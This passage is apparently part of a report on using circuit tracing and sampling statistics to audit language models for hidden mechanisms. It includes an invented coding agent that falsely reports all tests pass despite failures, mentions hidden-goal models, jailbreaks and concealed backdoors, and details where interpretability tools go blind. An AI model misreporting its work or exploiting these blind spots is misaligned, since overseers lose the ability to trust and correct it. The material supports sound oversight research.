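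A pipeline can discard items at several stages, so the auditor should sample what each stage discards. In Patel and colleagues' pipeline, pruning removes weak features, the annotating model leaves others ungrouped, the final round drops whole groups, and the judge discards most of the graphs. On 15 dense graphs, the full pipeline put only about 208 features into supernodes on average. Reading a random sample of the ungrouped features would show whether the annotating model was discarding more than syntax and noise.

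If an open search finds a mechanism and an intervention confirms it, the auditor has proved that it exists, however many false alarms came first. An open search that finds nothing doesn't set an upper limit on how common any mechanism is, because the bound for random samples depends on the detector's sensitivity, and nobody can measure sensitivity to a mechanism that nobody has described. Planted mechanisms give an estimate of sensitivity only for mechanisms like them, and the quirky models show how much the result can vary between tasks. To put a limit on a rate, the auditor needs two-stage sampling and must then say which mechanisms the readers would have recognised.

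## Turning a chosen transcript into a question that a graph can answer

An attribution graph explains only one token of a transcript, so the auditor has to turn a broad question, such as "why did the agent do that?", into a question about a single token, and usually has to shorten the text before that token considerably.

In an invented example, a company asks a coding agent to repair a program that imports customer records. The agent edits the code and runs the tests, and the log lists 45 passes and three failures. It tries two more repairs, which don't help. Then it reports, "I rewrote the import function and ran the full test suite. All tests pass." The transcript is 30,000 tokens long.

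### Finding the token where the behaviour is decided

The auditor wants to find the word at which the false report became likely. One way is to cut the transcript at several points, have the model continue many times from each, and count how many continuations conceal the failures. The table gives invented results for 50 continuations per point.

| Transcript kept up to | Continuations that conceal the failures |
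|---|---|
| The end of the last test log | 28% |
| "I rewrote the import function" | 30% |
| "and ran the full test suite." | 34% |
| "All" | 96% |
| "tests pass" | 100% |

The target token is "All" because the large jump comes there. "Pass" completes the false statement, but it would be a poor target because the outcome was nearly certain by then. The small increases earlier in the table mean little because, with 50 continuations per point, two shares near 30% must differ by about 18 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

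Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with the hidden-goal model's reply about law schools. They sampled endings starting at the blank line after the list and traced the first word after that line, where the reply turned to voting or the emergency services.

Concealment sometimes becomes likely earlier than the auditor expects. Suppose it became likely when the agent wrote in its working notes that the remaining failures "look unrelated to my change". A graph for "All" would trace back to that excuse but wouldn't show why the agent wrote it, because the graph takes all the text before the target token as given. To find that out, the auditor would have to trace a word in the excuse.

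### One token or the difference between two

Suppose that at the decisive point the model gives "All" a probability of 33% and "Three", which would begin an honest report, 50%. A graph for "All" alone will include many features that don't explain why the model would choose one word over the other. Lindsey and colleagues call these parts of a graph "boring" circuits. On an addition problem, for example, many features just make the model more likely to write a number, regardless of which one.

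Tracing the difference between two tokens' scores removes much of this. A model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, here ln(0.33/0.50), or about −0.4. Because the graph's edges are linear, a feature's direct effect on the difference is its effect on "All" minus its effect on "Three". A feature that adds 0.8 to "All" and 0.7 to "Three" contributes only 0.1.

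Ameisen and colleagues made a graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One path, from "plays" and "sport", promoted basketball, football and other sports. Another, from the name, promoted basketball and suppressed football. If an auditor traced basketball minus football, the general path would shrink because it promotes both, and the path from the name would be easier to see.

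Tracing the difference between two tokens' logits works only if the tokens lead to different behaviour, which the auditor can check by having the model continue from each. In the law-school reply, the biased ending could begin with "Remember" or "By the way". Subtracting one logit from the other would cancel the features that caused the change of subject, so it is better to trace a single token there. The neuron-tracing method used in *ADAG* starts from the sum of the five highest logits. This helps find what the likely words have in common, but a feature that raises "All" and lowers "Three" by the same amount would cancel out in the sum.

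### Shortening the context

Most of the 30,000 tokens in the example are file listings and code. The auditor can remove them in blocks and measure the logit difference between "All" and "Three" after each cut, which takes one run of the model each time. The auditor should decide beforehand how large a change is acceptable, for instance 0.5. Suppose removing the file listings gives probabilities of 31% and 52%. The difference has changed by 0.1, so the listings can be left out. If the auditor then removes the two failed repairs and the probabilities become 6% and 88%, the difference has changed by about 2.3. The failed repairs evidently contribute to the false report and have to stay.

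A transcript's formatting can matter as much as its content. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often stored important information at line breaks and punctuation. In the rhyming couplet they studied, changing the planned word had an effect only when made at the line break before the second line. Joining a transcript's lines to tidy it may therefore remove the information the audit is looking for.

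A shortened prompt can produce the same word for a different reason, so matching probabilities are not enough. The auditor should also compare the features most active at the decisive point in the long and short versions, which doesn't require a full graph. If the auditor changes the log to show 48 passes and no failures, the probabilities should shift by a similar amount in both versions. The auditor should also have the model write the rest of the report several times, to check that it still conceals the failures and doesn't correct itself in the next sentence. Shortening can also make a prompt look like a test, so features that represent being tested are a reason to reject the short version if they are active only there.

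### Why some graphs remain unreadable

Many graphs are unreadable even with a good target token. Anthropic's two papers from March 2025 describe several causes, which affect different kinds of safety-relevant prompts.

One cause is that the graphs treat attention as given. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph for its answer, "B", led back to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step affected the answer by directing attention to that option. The researchers found many cases in which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless". It is therefore likely to affect multiple-choice safety tests and prompts on which a model has to choose between sources, such as a user's instructions and a conflicting instruction hidden in a web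 page. When Haiku worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested, the graph did not show why the model attended to the suggestion. In the coding example, a graph might show that "45 passed" promoted "All" but not why the model attended less to the three failures.

Large error nodes are a particular problem with unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal to its origin. Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) often use codes or odd spelling and will have the same problem. Missing features can also be mistaken for a missing mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined. For the other poems,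 they could not tell whether the model hadn't planned a rhyme or the transcoder had no features for the planned words.

An auditor can measure the size of this problem before reading a graph by computing the replacement score, which is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes only through features, not error nodes. For one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

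Long chains of internal reasoning are hard to trace because errors accumulate and one missing feature can break the chain. If each step independently had a 90% chance of appearing in the graph, a six-step chain would appear in full only 53% of the time. The replacement model also diverges further from the original model over many layers. When Ameisen and colleagues altered features in both models, the effects just one layer later had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The hardest prompts to trace would be those on which a model silently plans several moves ahead, such as how to hide a backdoor from a reviewer, and its written reasoning is also least informative on these prompts.

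Some behaviours have no decisive token. The coding agent could have written that the import function "now handles the main cases and is ready for review", which is misleading although no single word is false. Slanted advice, flattery and deliberately mediocre research can also be spread over hundreds of words.

A model may also behave as it does because some of its features are inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain an invented answer, an analyst has to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but a graph includes only active features by default. The same difficulty arises whenever an auditor asks why a model didn't refuse, warn the user or report a problem. Ameisen and colleagues handled it by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and an unknown "Michael Batkin", and examining features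 active on at least one of the prompts. In the coding example, the auditor could compare the false report with a run in which the agent admitted the failures, then add any features that were active only in the honest run to the false report's graph.

### Tracing attention

Anthropic addressed the first of these problems within months. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention by breaking it down into pairs of features. An attention layer contains many heads, each of which decides separately which earlier positions to draw information from. Before heads convert their scores to a pattern of attention, the score between a current position *q* and an earlier position *k* is

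score = *x*(*q*)ᵀ *W* *x*(*k*)

where *x* is the model's internal state at each position and *W* is a fixed matrix for that head. If each state is written as a sum of features plus a remainder, multiplying out the expression gives one term for each pair of features. The largest terms show which pairs raised or lowered the score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph, so an analyst can see which heads to examine.

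On the question about the war, the method showed that certain heads attended to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. The researchers tested this by suppressing these features on the correct option and adding them to a wrong one. They also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and others when it didn't, whereas the researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". An auditor investigating the coding agent would want to know whether similar heads respond when a claim about the tests doesn't match the log.

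The method has drawbacks. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so Kamath and colleagues switched from transcoders to sparse autoencoders at every layer. This keeps each route short, but effects that pass through the MLPs are no longer linear and may be more specific to the prompt. An analyst also still has to work out by hand why a head attended to one position rather than another, which is the question about the three failed tests. Error nodes remain a problem too. In the example about the war, they hid how the model had computed the "correct answer" features.

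### Tracing the model's own neurons

Arora and colleagues avoid a transcoder's imitation errors by tracing the model's own neurons. As *ADAG* describes it, their method leaves the model's normal computation unchanged, then works backwards from the output, treating each non-linear operation as multiplication by the constant it amounted to on that prompt. A neuron's score is its activity multiplied by the effect that a small change in that activity would have on the target. The circuit consists of the neurons that score above a threshold (0.5% of the target's value in *ADAG*).

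This should help with the scrambled request, where the transcoder lacked suitable features, but not with attention, because the method also ignores how the model formed its attention patterns. The neurons still need labels, and labelling them from nearby text can mislead. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. It is also unclear how neurons compare with learned features. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons on their measures. Arora and colleagues' finding on sparsity favours neurons more, but the two groups used different models, tracing methods and comparisons.

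Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", dated 15 October 2026, that neurons are easier to understand than researchers had believed. If so, the case for tracing them is stronger. Cammarata estimated that about 7% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have two related jobs, in addition to the 90% with one main job. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

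Cammarata's explanation is that neurons acquire related meanings as they develop. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A well-known neuron in an image model, which responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, turns out to detect a V shape.

Critics doubt how much this changes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Cammarata describes the language-model audit as preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come. thezvi notes that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Nanda's other objection, reported by Hindustan Times, matters more for an audit. He argued that a neuron that looks harmless could be part of a dangerous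 plan when another neuron is active at the same time.

Even on Cammarata's figures, understanding most neurons doesn't guarantee understanding the graph. A circuit of 100 typical neurons would contain two to four that nobody understands, and these could be the important ones. Clear labels also don't explain attention, and they don't help when the transcript has no decisive token.

None of this work updates the estimate that about a quarter of graphs give satisfying insight. Kamath and colleagues report case studies rather than a success rate, and the automated pipeline's 97 out of 100 came from simple questions with a known intermediate step. Attention tracing has probably raised the share, but an auditor still has to measure it on the prompts being audited.

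### Graphs of a whole response

When no single token captures the behaviour, an auditor can trace several tokens and merge their graphs. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Risk and Refusal* when studying how language models reply to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. A reply can fail such a person without containing a harmful word, for example by overlooking signs of distress.

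The researchers selected 20 replies that had scored badly for such inattention, from the small models Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. In each reply they chose up to ten words that distinguished it from the other replies and traced the first token of each word, which produced 165 graphs. They merged the graphs for each reply by averaging each feature's rank over the traced words. A rank near 0 meant that the feature was among the most influential in that graph, and a feature absent from the graph got the worst rank, 1.

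This average favours influences spread across the reply. A feature ranked 0.1 in all ten graphs averages 0.1, while a feature ranked 0.01 in one graph and absent from the other nine averages about 0.9 and almost disappears from the merged graph. The merged graph is therefore suitable for studying a general tendency, such as evasiveness, but not the coding agent's false report, where one word mattered most.

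Features for hedging and disclaimers appeared in Gemma's graphs for five of six replies. Llama's graphs had features for apology and the style of internet forums. In Qwen's graphs, concepts related to suicide risk were only weakly connected to a general template for supportive letters. These patterns suggest that a model can represent the danger and still write a generic reply. But the researchers call the graphs descriptive and did not test them by intervention. They also traced only poor replies, so the same features might be just as prominent in good ones. Choosing distinctive words may also have been a disadvantage, because it gives less weight to the stock phrases that make a reply generic.

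The tracing only partly reproduced how the replies were generated. The traced model's most likely token matched the actual one in 118 of the 165 graphs (72%). One reason for the mismatches is that the researchers generated the replies with compressed versions of the models, to save memory, but traced them at higher precision. The other is that no transcoders were available for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so they traced its seven replies through a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, and the tokens matched in only 38 of those 70 graphs. These graphs show how Qwen3-1.7B would process text that another model wrote, so they are at best indirect evidence of how Qwen2.5-1.5B produced it.

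The study also made a larger substitution by running its graph analysis on three models that were not in its main evaluation. It did so because the eight models in that evaluation lacked either open weights or compatible transcoders. Goel and colleagues disclose this and present the graphs as exploratory. An auditor who did not mention the substitution would lead readers to think the graphs explained the eight models' behaviour.

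### Recording substitutions

Auditors have good reasons to replace a difficult item with an easier one, but the results then describe the easier items. Suppose 40% of an agent's sessions are long, and a worrying mechanism is active in 10% of the long sessions and 1% of the short ones, for an overall rate of 4.6%. If the auditor draws sessions at random but replaces every long one with a short one, even a perfect audit will find a rate of 1%. Replacing scrambled jailbreaks with plainly worded requests, or vague reports with clearly false ones, also changes the population being measured.

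A workable rule is that a substitute may replace the original only if it is an edited version of the same transcript, is run through the same model, addresses the same decision and passes checks the auditor set beforehand. Otherwise, the auditor keeps the original in the record as unread and treats the substitute as a separate, hand-picked prompt that can support only a mechanism claim.

The log for the coding transcript might look like this.

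| Substitution | Reason | Result of the check | Takes the original's place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File listings removed, leaving 900 tokens | Context too long | Logit difference changed by 0.1, same main features active | Yes |
| Failed repairs removed as well | Graph too crowded | Logit difference changed by 2.3 | No |
| "Pass" traced instead of "All" | Large error nodes | Outcome almost certain before "pass" | No |
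| New task with one failed test | Easier to read | Different transcript | No |
| Same text traced in a smaller model | No transcoder for the original model | Different model | No |

The auditor should make each log entry before looking at the substitute prompt's graph. Someone who tries five versions and records only the one with a clear graph has selected for readability, and perhaps for a particular answer, so the log should include rejected versions. It should also include the original transcript's identifier and, if the transcript came from a random sample, its probability of selection.

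## Accounting for prompts whose graphs cannot be read

When a graph is unreadable and no valid substitute exists, the auditor records the prompt as unread and has to decide what to assume about it. Dropping it means assuming that it resembles the prompts with readable graphs. This would do little harm if graphs failed at random, but tracing tends to fail on scrambled text, long hidden reasoning and decisions made through attention. Dangerous mechanisms may well be more common on such prompts.

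Suppose an auditor draws 300 prompts at random from deployment traffic and gets readable graphs for 75, none of which shows the mechanism the auditor is looking for. The mechanism's rate could be at most 3.9%, at most 16%, or almost anything up to 75%, depending on what the auditor assumes about the other 225 prompts.

### Unreadable, clean or missed

Each of the 300 prompts has one of three outcomes: the graph is unreadable, the graph is readable and the mechanism is absent, or the graph is readable but the auditor missed the mechanism. The auditor knows which graphs are unreadable but can't tell the other two outcomes apart, because the auditor records both as "nothing found".

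An analyst can miss a mechanism even in a graph that seems clear. Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways at work on almost every prompt they investigated, so someone who has found one convincing explanation may stop too early. In the graph for the soup recipe, the ordinary recipe features contributed more to "Chocolate" than the hidden goal did. An analyst who labelled only the recipe features would have found a plausible mechanism in a readable graph and missed the goal. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that the replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original, in which case the dangerous one might not be in the graph.

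An audit's sensitivity on a single prompt is therefore the probability that the graph is readable when the mechanism is active, multiplied by the probability that the analyst then notices the mechanism. The calculations below start by assuming that analysts notice everything in a readable graph.

### Three bounds from one sample

If readability is unrelated to the mechanism, the 75 readable prompts are a random sample. The formula for samples with no findings then gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/75), or 3.9%.

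Now suppose unreadable prompts are five times likelier to contain the mechanism. If its rate among readable prompts is *b*, its rate among unreadable ones is 5*b*, and the overall rate is

0.25 × *b* + 0.75 × 5*b* = 4*b*

On this assumption, only one in 16 prompts that contain the mechanism has a readable graph, compared with one in four prompts overall. The 75 clean graphs still limit *b* to 3.9%, so the overall rate could be as high as 15.7%.

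If we assume nothing about the 225 unreadable prompts, all of them could contain the mechanism, which would be 75% of the sample. Allowing for sampling error raises the upper bound for the whole population to about 79%.

More generally, if a share *r* of the prompts is readable and the unreadable ones are *k* times as likely as the readable ones to contain the mechanism, the bound is *b* × (*r* + (1 − *r*)*k*), as long as *kb* is at most 1.

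| How much likelier unreadable prompts are to contain the mechanism | Upper bound on the overall rate |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 3.9% |
| Twice as likely | 6.9% |
| Five times | 15.7% |
| Ten times | 30% |
| No assumption | 75% of the sample |

If analysts notice the mechanism in only 80% of the readable graphs that contain it, these figures rise further, from 3.9% to 4.9% and from 15.7% to 19.6%.

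An auditor can also start from a target rate and use the formula to find what it requires of the unreadable prompts. To claim that the rate is below 10%, the auditor has to argue that unreadable prompts are at most about three times as likely as readable ones to contain the mechanism. That number is easier to argue about sensibly than whether the graphs failed "at random".

### Worst-case bounds in surveys

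Survey researchers have the same problem when people don't answer. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, work out what a survey can establish without assumptions about the missing answers. If a share *r* of the sample responds and a share *m* of the respondents have some characteristic, the share of the population with that characteristic lies between *rm* and *rm* + (1 − *r*). The lower limit assumes that no nonrespondent has the characteristic, and the upper limit assumes that all of them do.

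Their example uses a survey that set out to interview 6,812 young Americans. In 1991 it had the employment status of 5,556 of them, of whom 78.0% were employed. The employment rate for the whole group was therefore between 63.6%, if none of the others had a job, and 82.1%, if all of them did. Sampling error made each limit uncertain by little more than a percentage point, much less than the 18-point gap between them.

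A larger sample would therefore do little to narrow the gap, and neither would tracing more graphs. If the auditor traced 3,000 prompts and 750 were readable and clean, the bound that assumes graphs fail at random would drop from 3.9% to 0.4%, but the worst case would still be 75% of the sample. An auditor who reports only the 0.4% relies on that assumption far more heavily than one who reports only the 3.9%.

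Statisticians have long disagreed about the value of worst-case bounds. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey used them in 1954 to assess the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour. But Jiang and Ding (2018) note in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* that Cochran had already pointed out that the bounds were often too wide to be useful. Horowitz and Manski defend them as something researchers can agree on even when they disagree about the missing data. In an audit, a range of 0% to 75% is useless as an estimate, but it shows readers how much of a lower figure comes from the auditor's assumptions.

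Jiang and Ding narrow the bounds by using the reasons data are missing. In their study of HIV in rural Malawi, some people had no test result because they had moved away, which probably had little to do with their HIV status. Others had refused or were in hospital, which might well have been related to it. The method sets aside cases missing for unrelated reasons and applies the worst case only to the rest. Together with repeated tests of the same people, this more than halved the width of the bounds.

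Suppose 60 of the audit's 225 missing graphs are missing because a server failed overnight. Excluding those prompts leaves 240, of which 165 might contain the mechanism, so the worst case falls from 75% to 69%. To lower it to 16%, the auditor would have to show that all but 14 of the 225 failures were unrelated to the mechanism. This is hard to show for most failures in circuit tracing, which have causes such as large error nodes. When it is unclear whether a cause is related to the mechanism, Jiang and Ding recommend classifying it each way and reporting how the bounds change.

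### The rule for untestable items in financial audits

Financial auditors often test a sample of a company's records, and sometimes they can't test an item they have selected. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), the British regulator's version of the international standard on audit sampling, requires auditors who can't apply the planned procedure or a suitable alternative to count the item as a deviation when testing the company's controls, and as a misstatement when testing amounts. The Australian AUASB's standard has the same wording.

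The standard gives lost documents as an example of why an auditor might be unable to test an item. It allows a replacement only where the test doesn't apply, as with a properly cancelled cheque. In a circuit-based audit, the equivalent of the cancelled cheque might be a log entry with no reply from the model because the user closed the page. A prompt with an unreadable graph is more like the lost document, since the model did reply but the auditor can't examine how it produced the reply.

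This rule would count the 225 unreadable prompts as 225 cases of the mechanism, which is the worst case again. Circuit tracing leaves far too many graphs unreadable to pass such a test. An audit of 300 prompts that found no cases of the mechanism could support a rate below 5% at 95% confidence only if at most eight graphs were unreadable.

The American standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, is more flexible and probably a better model. Auditors can leave items unexamined if counting them as misstated wouldn't change the conclusion. If it would, they should consider other procedures that might give them enough evidence to reach a conclusion. They should also consider whether the reasons they couldn't examine the items affect their assessment of the risk of fraud.

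This last question matters because the company being audited keeps the records. If missing documents didn't count against it, it could lose the inconvenient ones. A developer that supplies the transcoder for an audit of its own model is in a similar position. If auditors drop unreadable graphs, the developer faces no penalty for a poor transcoder, which may even make the model look safer.

### An absent mechanism or a blind tool

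In the study of rhyming poetry, features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems. That share is the fraction of poems in which the model planned a word, multiplied by the fraction of those plans that the transcoder captured. Claude 3.5 Haiku might plan in every poem while the transcoder captures half the plans, or plan in half the poems while the transcoder captures them all, or both fractions might be about 70%. A feature's absence is therefore hard to interpret, because we can't tell from the graphs alone which of these is true.

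Researchers have since looked for planning in other models, with mixed results. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested the small open model Gemma-2-2B on the same couplet about a carrot. The model produced a rhyme, "habit", but the study found no evidence that it had planned the word. The tool may again have missed planning that was there. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that even a rule designed to find rhyme features in Qwen-3 models missed a fair number of them.

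Separating the two explanations requires a method that doesn't depend on features. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, first used open transcoders to study four small models. At the line break, where Haiku had stored its plans, features pointing to the coming rhyme were no more common than in the middle of a line. Jacopin then tested Gemma 2 2B without a transcoder, by activation patching, which means copying internal activity from one run of a model into another. The two runs used poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Jacopin copied the model's entire state at every layer, at the line break after that word, and had the model write the fourth line.

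With patching, the other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with four without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. The patch did affect the output, since 33 lines opened with the other poem's rhyme word, compared with four before patching. It seems the transcoder revealed no plan because there was none at this position in this model. Jacopin still describes planning at the line break as "not recovered" rather than refuted.

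A tool can also make the opposite error and find information that the model doesn't use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal state) to predict the rhyme from the line break. The probes worked well on the largest models from three families. But when the researchers patched the line break, the rhyme changed substantially only in Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of samples. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B had the information at the line break but took the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead.

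Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a much broader conclusion after steering 23 models with between one and 32 billion parameters: they call implicit planning universal. They found that changing a model's internal state at the end of the first line could change both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. This conflicts less with Jacopin's result than it seems to, because Maar and colleagues used whichever position worked best for each model, including the last word of the line, while Jacopin tested the line break. An auditor who reports that a model "does not plan" therefore needs to say what would have counted as planning and where they looked for it.

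None of these studies tested the poems in which Haiku's planning features were missing, so what happened there is still unknown.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism that would be active on the chosen prompts. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the mechanism. An audit with 25% sensitivity and no false alarms would pass 75 of these and all 900 models without it, so a model that passed would still have a 75 in 975 chance (7.7%) of having the mechanism. With 90% sensitivity, the chance would be 10 in 910 (1.1%).

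A clean result multiplies the odds of danger by 1 − *s*, where *s* is the sensitivity. At 25% sensitivity the odds fall by a quarter, and at 90% they fall by nine-tenths. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a clean result from their method would justify only a very modest update, which is what we would expect at 25% sensitivity.

The sensitivity of a whole audit could be much higher than the 25% share of readable graphs. If the mechanism is active on ten prompts and the auditor has an independent 25% chance of finding it on each, the audit will find it 94% of the time. A clean result would then lower the 10% prior to 0.6%.

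The failures may not be independent. If the transcoder has no feature for a hidden goal, it will probably miss the goal on all ten prompts. In the extreme case, where the tool reveals the mechanism on either every prompt or none, the sensitivity stays at 25% no matter how many prompts the auditor traces. Auditors should therefore estimate the sensitivity of the whole procedure instead of calculating it from the success rate per graph.

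### Measuring sensitivity with planted faults

Planting known faults in copies of a model is the most direct way to estimate an audit's sensitivity. The auditors should follow the same procedure as in the real audit, without knowing which copies have a fault. They also need to examine some unaltered copies to measure how often they raise false alarms.

Unreadable graphs must be counted here too. Suppose a planted mechanism is active on 40 prompts, 11 of the graphs are readable, and the auditors find the mechanism in 10 of those. The sensitivity per prompt is 91% if the unreadable graphs are left out and 25% if they are included. A reader told only the 91% figure would be far too reassured by a clean audit.

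Medical researchers call the stricter count "intention to diagnose". Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) recommend it in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. An unclear scan of a patient who has the disease counts as a missed case, and an unclear scan of a healthy patient counts as a false alarm. One review they describe compared ways of handling unreadable scans of the heart's arteries. Calcium in the vessel wall often makes these scans hard to read, and it tends to build up in diseased arteries, so the failures are not random. The test's AUROC was 0.93 with the strict approach, compared with 0.96–0.99 with the others.

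Planted faults can also show how much more likely a mechanism is to be active on unreadable prompts than on readable ones, which is the number that matters most in the 300-prompt example. If 25% of graphs are readable overall but only about 6% are readable when the planted mechanism is active, that ratio is about five. The auditor would then have some evidence for using the 16% bound instead of the 3.9% one.

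Estimating a whole audit's sensitivity reliably requires many altered models, because prompts given to the same model share blind spots. If auditors catch 18 of 20 planted faults, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%. If they initially put the probability of a fault at 10%, a clean result would then lower it to between 0.1% and 3.4%.

The larger uncertainty is whether the estimate applies to faults that nobody planted. A planted fault can be unusually easy to see, as it was in the model with a hidden goal. Lindsey and colleagues trained that model's transcoder on text that included the fictional documents about reward-model biases, which plainly described what the researchers were looking for. In ordinary text, one of the transcoder's features was active almost only on that subject, so its meaning was easy to recognise. A goal that emerged by accident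 during training would have no such documents, and its features might be much harder to recognise. AuditBench also found that success depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

Evidence from medical testing suggests that the effect could be large. Pavlou and colleagues describe studies that recruit patients and healthy people separately, and so tend to compare the most severely ill patients with the healthiest people. A review of 184 studies found that this design overestimated a test's performance threefold. Planted faults may resemble the most severe cases, because researchers usually train them into a model until they reliably affect its behaviour.

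Auditors can make the planted faults more realistic by weakening them, combining them with ordinary training and leaving any documents about them out of the transcoder's training data. They can also test the procedure on natural faults that people have already found, but these are a biased sample too, because some method was able to detect them. It seems reasonable to treat the sensitivity to planted faults as an optimistic estimate, and to check whether the audit's conclusion would still hold if the true figure were half as high.

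### Testing the remedies

The most promising remedy is to try a second method on the failures, particularly on a random sample of them. Suppose the auditor randomly picks 50 of the 225 unreadable prompts, studies them with a slower method such as activation patching, and finds that the mechanism is clearly absent on all 50. This limits the mechanism's rate among unreadable prompts to 5.8%. Since unreadable prompts make up three quarters of the sample, the overall bound is about 4.4%, even if the mechanism occurs only on unreadable prompts. The auditor no longer needs to assume anything about how readability and the mechanism are related.

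The second method has to work on nearly all of the 50 prompts with unreadable graphs. If it gives no answer on ten of them, a fifth of the group is still unknown, and the worst case is again at least 15%. The method also has to test whether the model uses the information that the method finds. A probe like Ma and Rui's would have detected planning at the line break in two large models that didn't rely on it. Patching requires knowing fairly exactly what to look for, so it suits a search for a specific danger better than an open-ended search.

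Weighting by readability takes much less effort, but it corrects less than it appears to. The auditor estimates how likely each kind of prompt is to give a readable graph and gives more weight to the kinds that rarely do. Suppose the 300 prompts include 200 short ones, of which 70 are readable, and 100 long ones, of which five are. Each readable long prompt stands for 20 prompts. None of the 75 readable graphs shows the mechanism, so the weighted estimate is still zero. But with five readable long prompts, the auditor can rule out only rates above 45% among long prompts. Long prompts are a third of the sample, so the upper bound on the overall rate rises from 3.9% to 15%.

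Even that figure depends on the assumption that readability is unrelated to the mechanism among prompts of similar length. In the employment survey, the official weights gave an employment rate of 79.6%. Horowitz and Manski calculated that this would be right only if 86.7% of the nonrespondents had jobs, compared with 78.0% of the respondents. Other research had found lower employment among people who dropped out of the same survey, so the weights may have moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Weighting is still worth doing when readability clearly depends on something like length, but it can't correct for unmeasured causes or represent a kind of prompt that never gives a readable graph.

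Readers can't calculate any of these bounds unless the audit reports every attempt. "We found no sign of the mechanism in 75 graphs" could describe 75 attempts or 300. The record should include repeated attempts at the same prompt and give the cause of each failure, so that readers can decide which causes might be related to the danger.

Jacopin's experiments show how much the results of such attempts can differ. On one model, injecting a different feature for the same purpose changed the largest increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to almost 34,000-fold, but the probability still reached only 0.9%. Reporting only the best attempt, and only as a ratio, would have made a small effect look large.

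## How far a result on one prompt extends to others

Suppose an auditor has shown by intervention that, on one prompt, a model misreported a tool's result because an answer it had worked out earlier outweighed the tool's output. The claim that the model misreports tool results for this reason in general is a coverage claim, and it holds only if the same circuit operates on other prompts.

Four studies from 2026 measured how much circuits vary between prompts that a person would see as examples of the same task. Their results range from nearly identical circuits to almost completely different ones, largely because the researchers compared different things.

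### What the four studies found

The earliest paper, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, February 2026), uses a standard task in circuit research, which is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with the right name. It traces a separate circuit for each prompt. Its method works on the original model and finds the signals that make an attention head attend to one token rather than another. The prompts use 15 wordings, with the two names in either order. The paper compares two circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

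In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two families, one for each order of the names, and the prompts' wording made no clear difference. Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, had many smaller families based on wording.

GPT-2 uses many of the same components for both families of prompts, including an attention head that copies the correct name to the output, but this head receives different signals in each family. When the correct name comes second in the opening pair, the signals mark it as the second item of a pair. When it comes first, they are vaguer cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive, but the signals clearly differ.

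Franco and colleagues also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese for a multilingual model, mGPT. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. They differed more between more distantly related languages (a correlation of 0.88), although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

In June 2026, Wu, Tonin and Cevher's *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* compared the edges of circuits found in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts that required choosing between singular and plural verbs. The circuits formed two groups according to sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Different templates also produced different circuits on two other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

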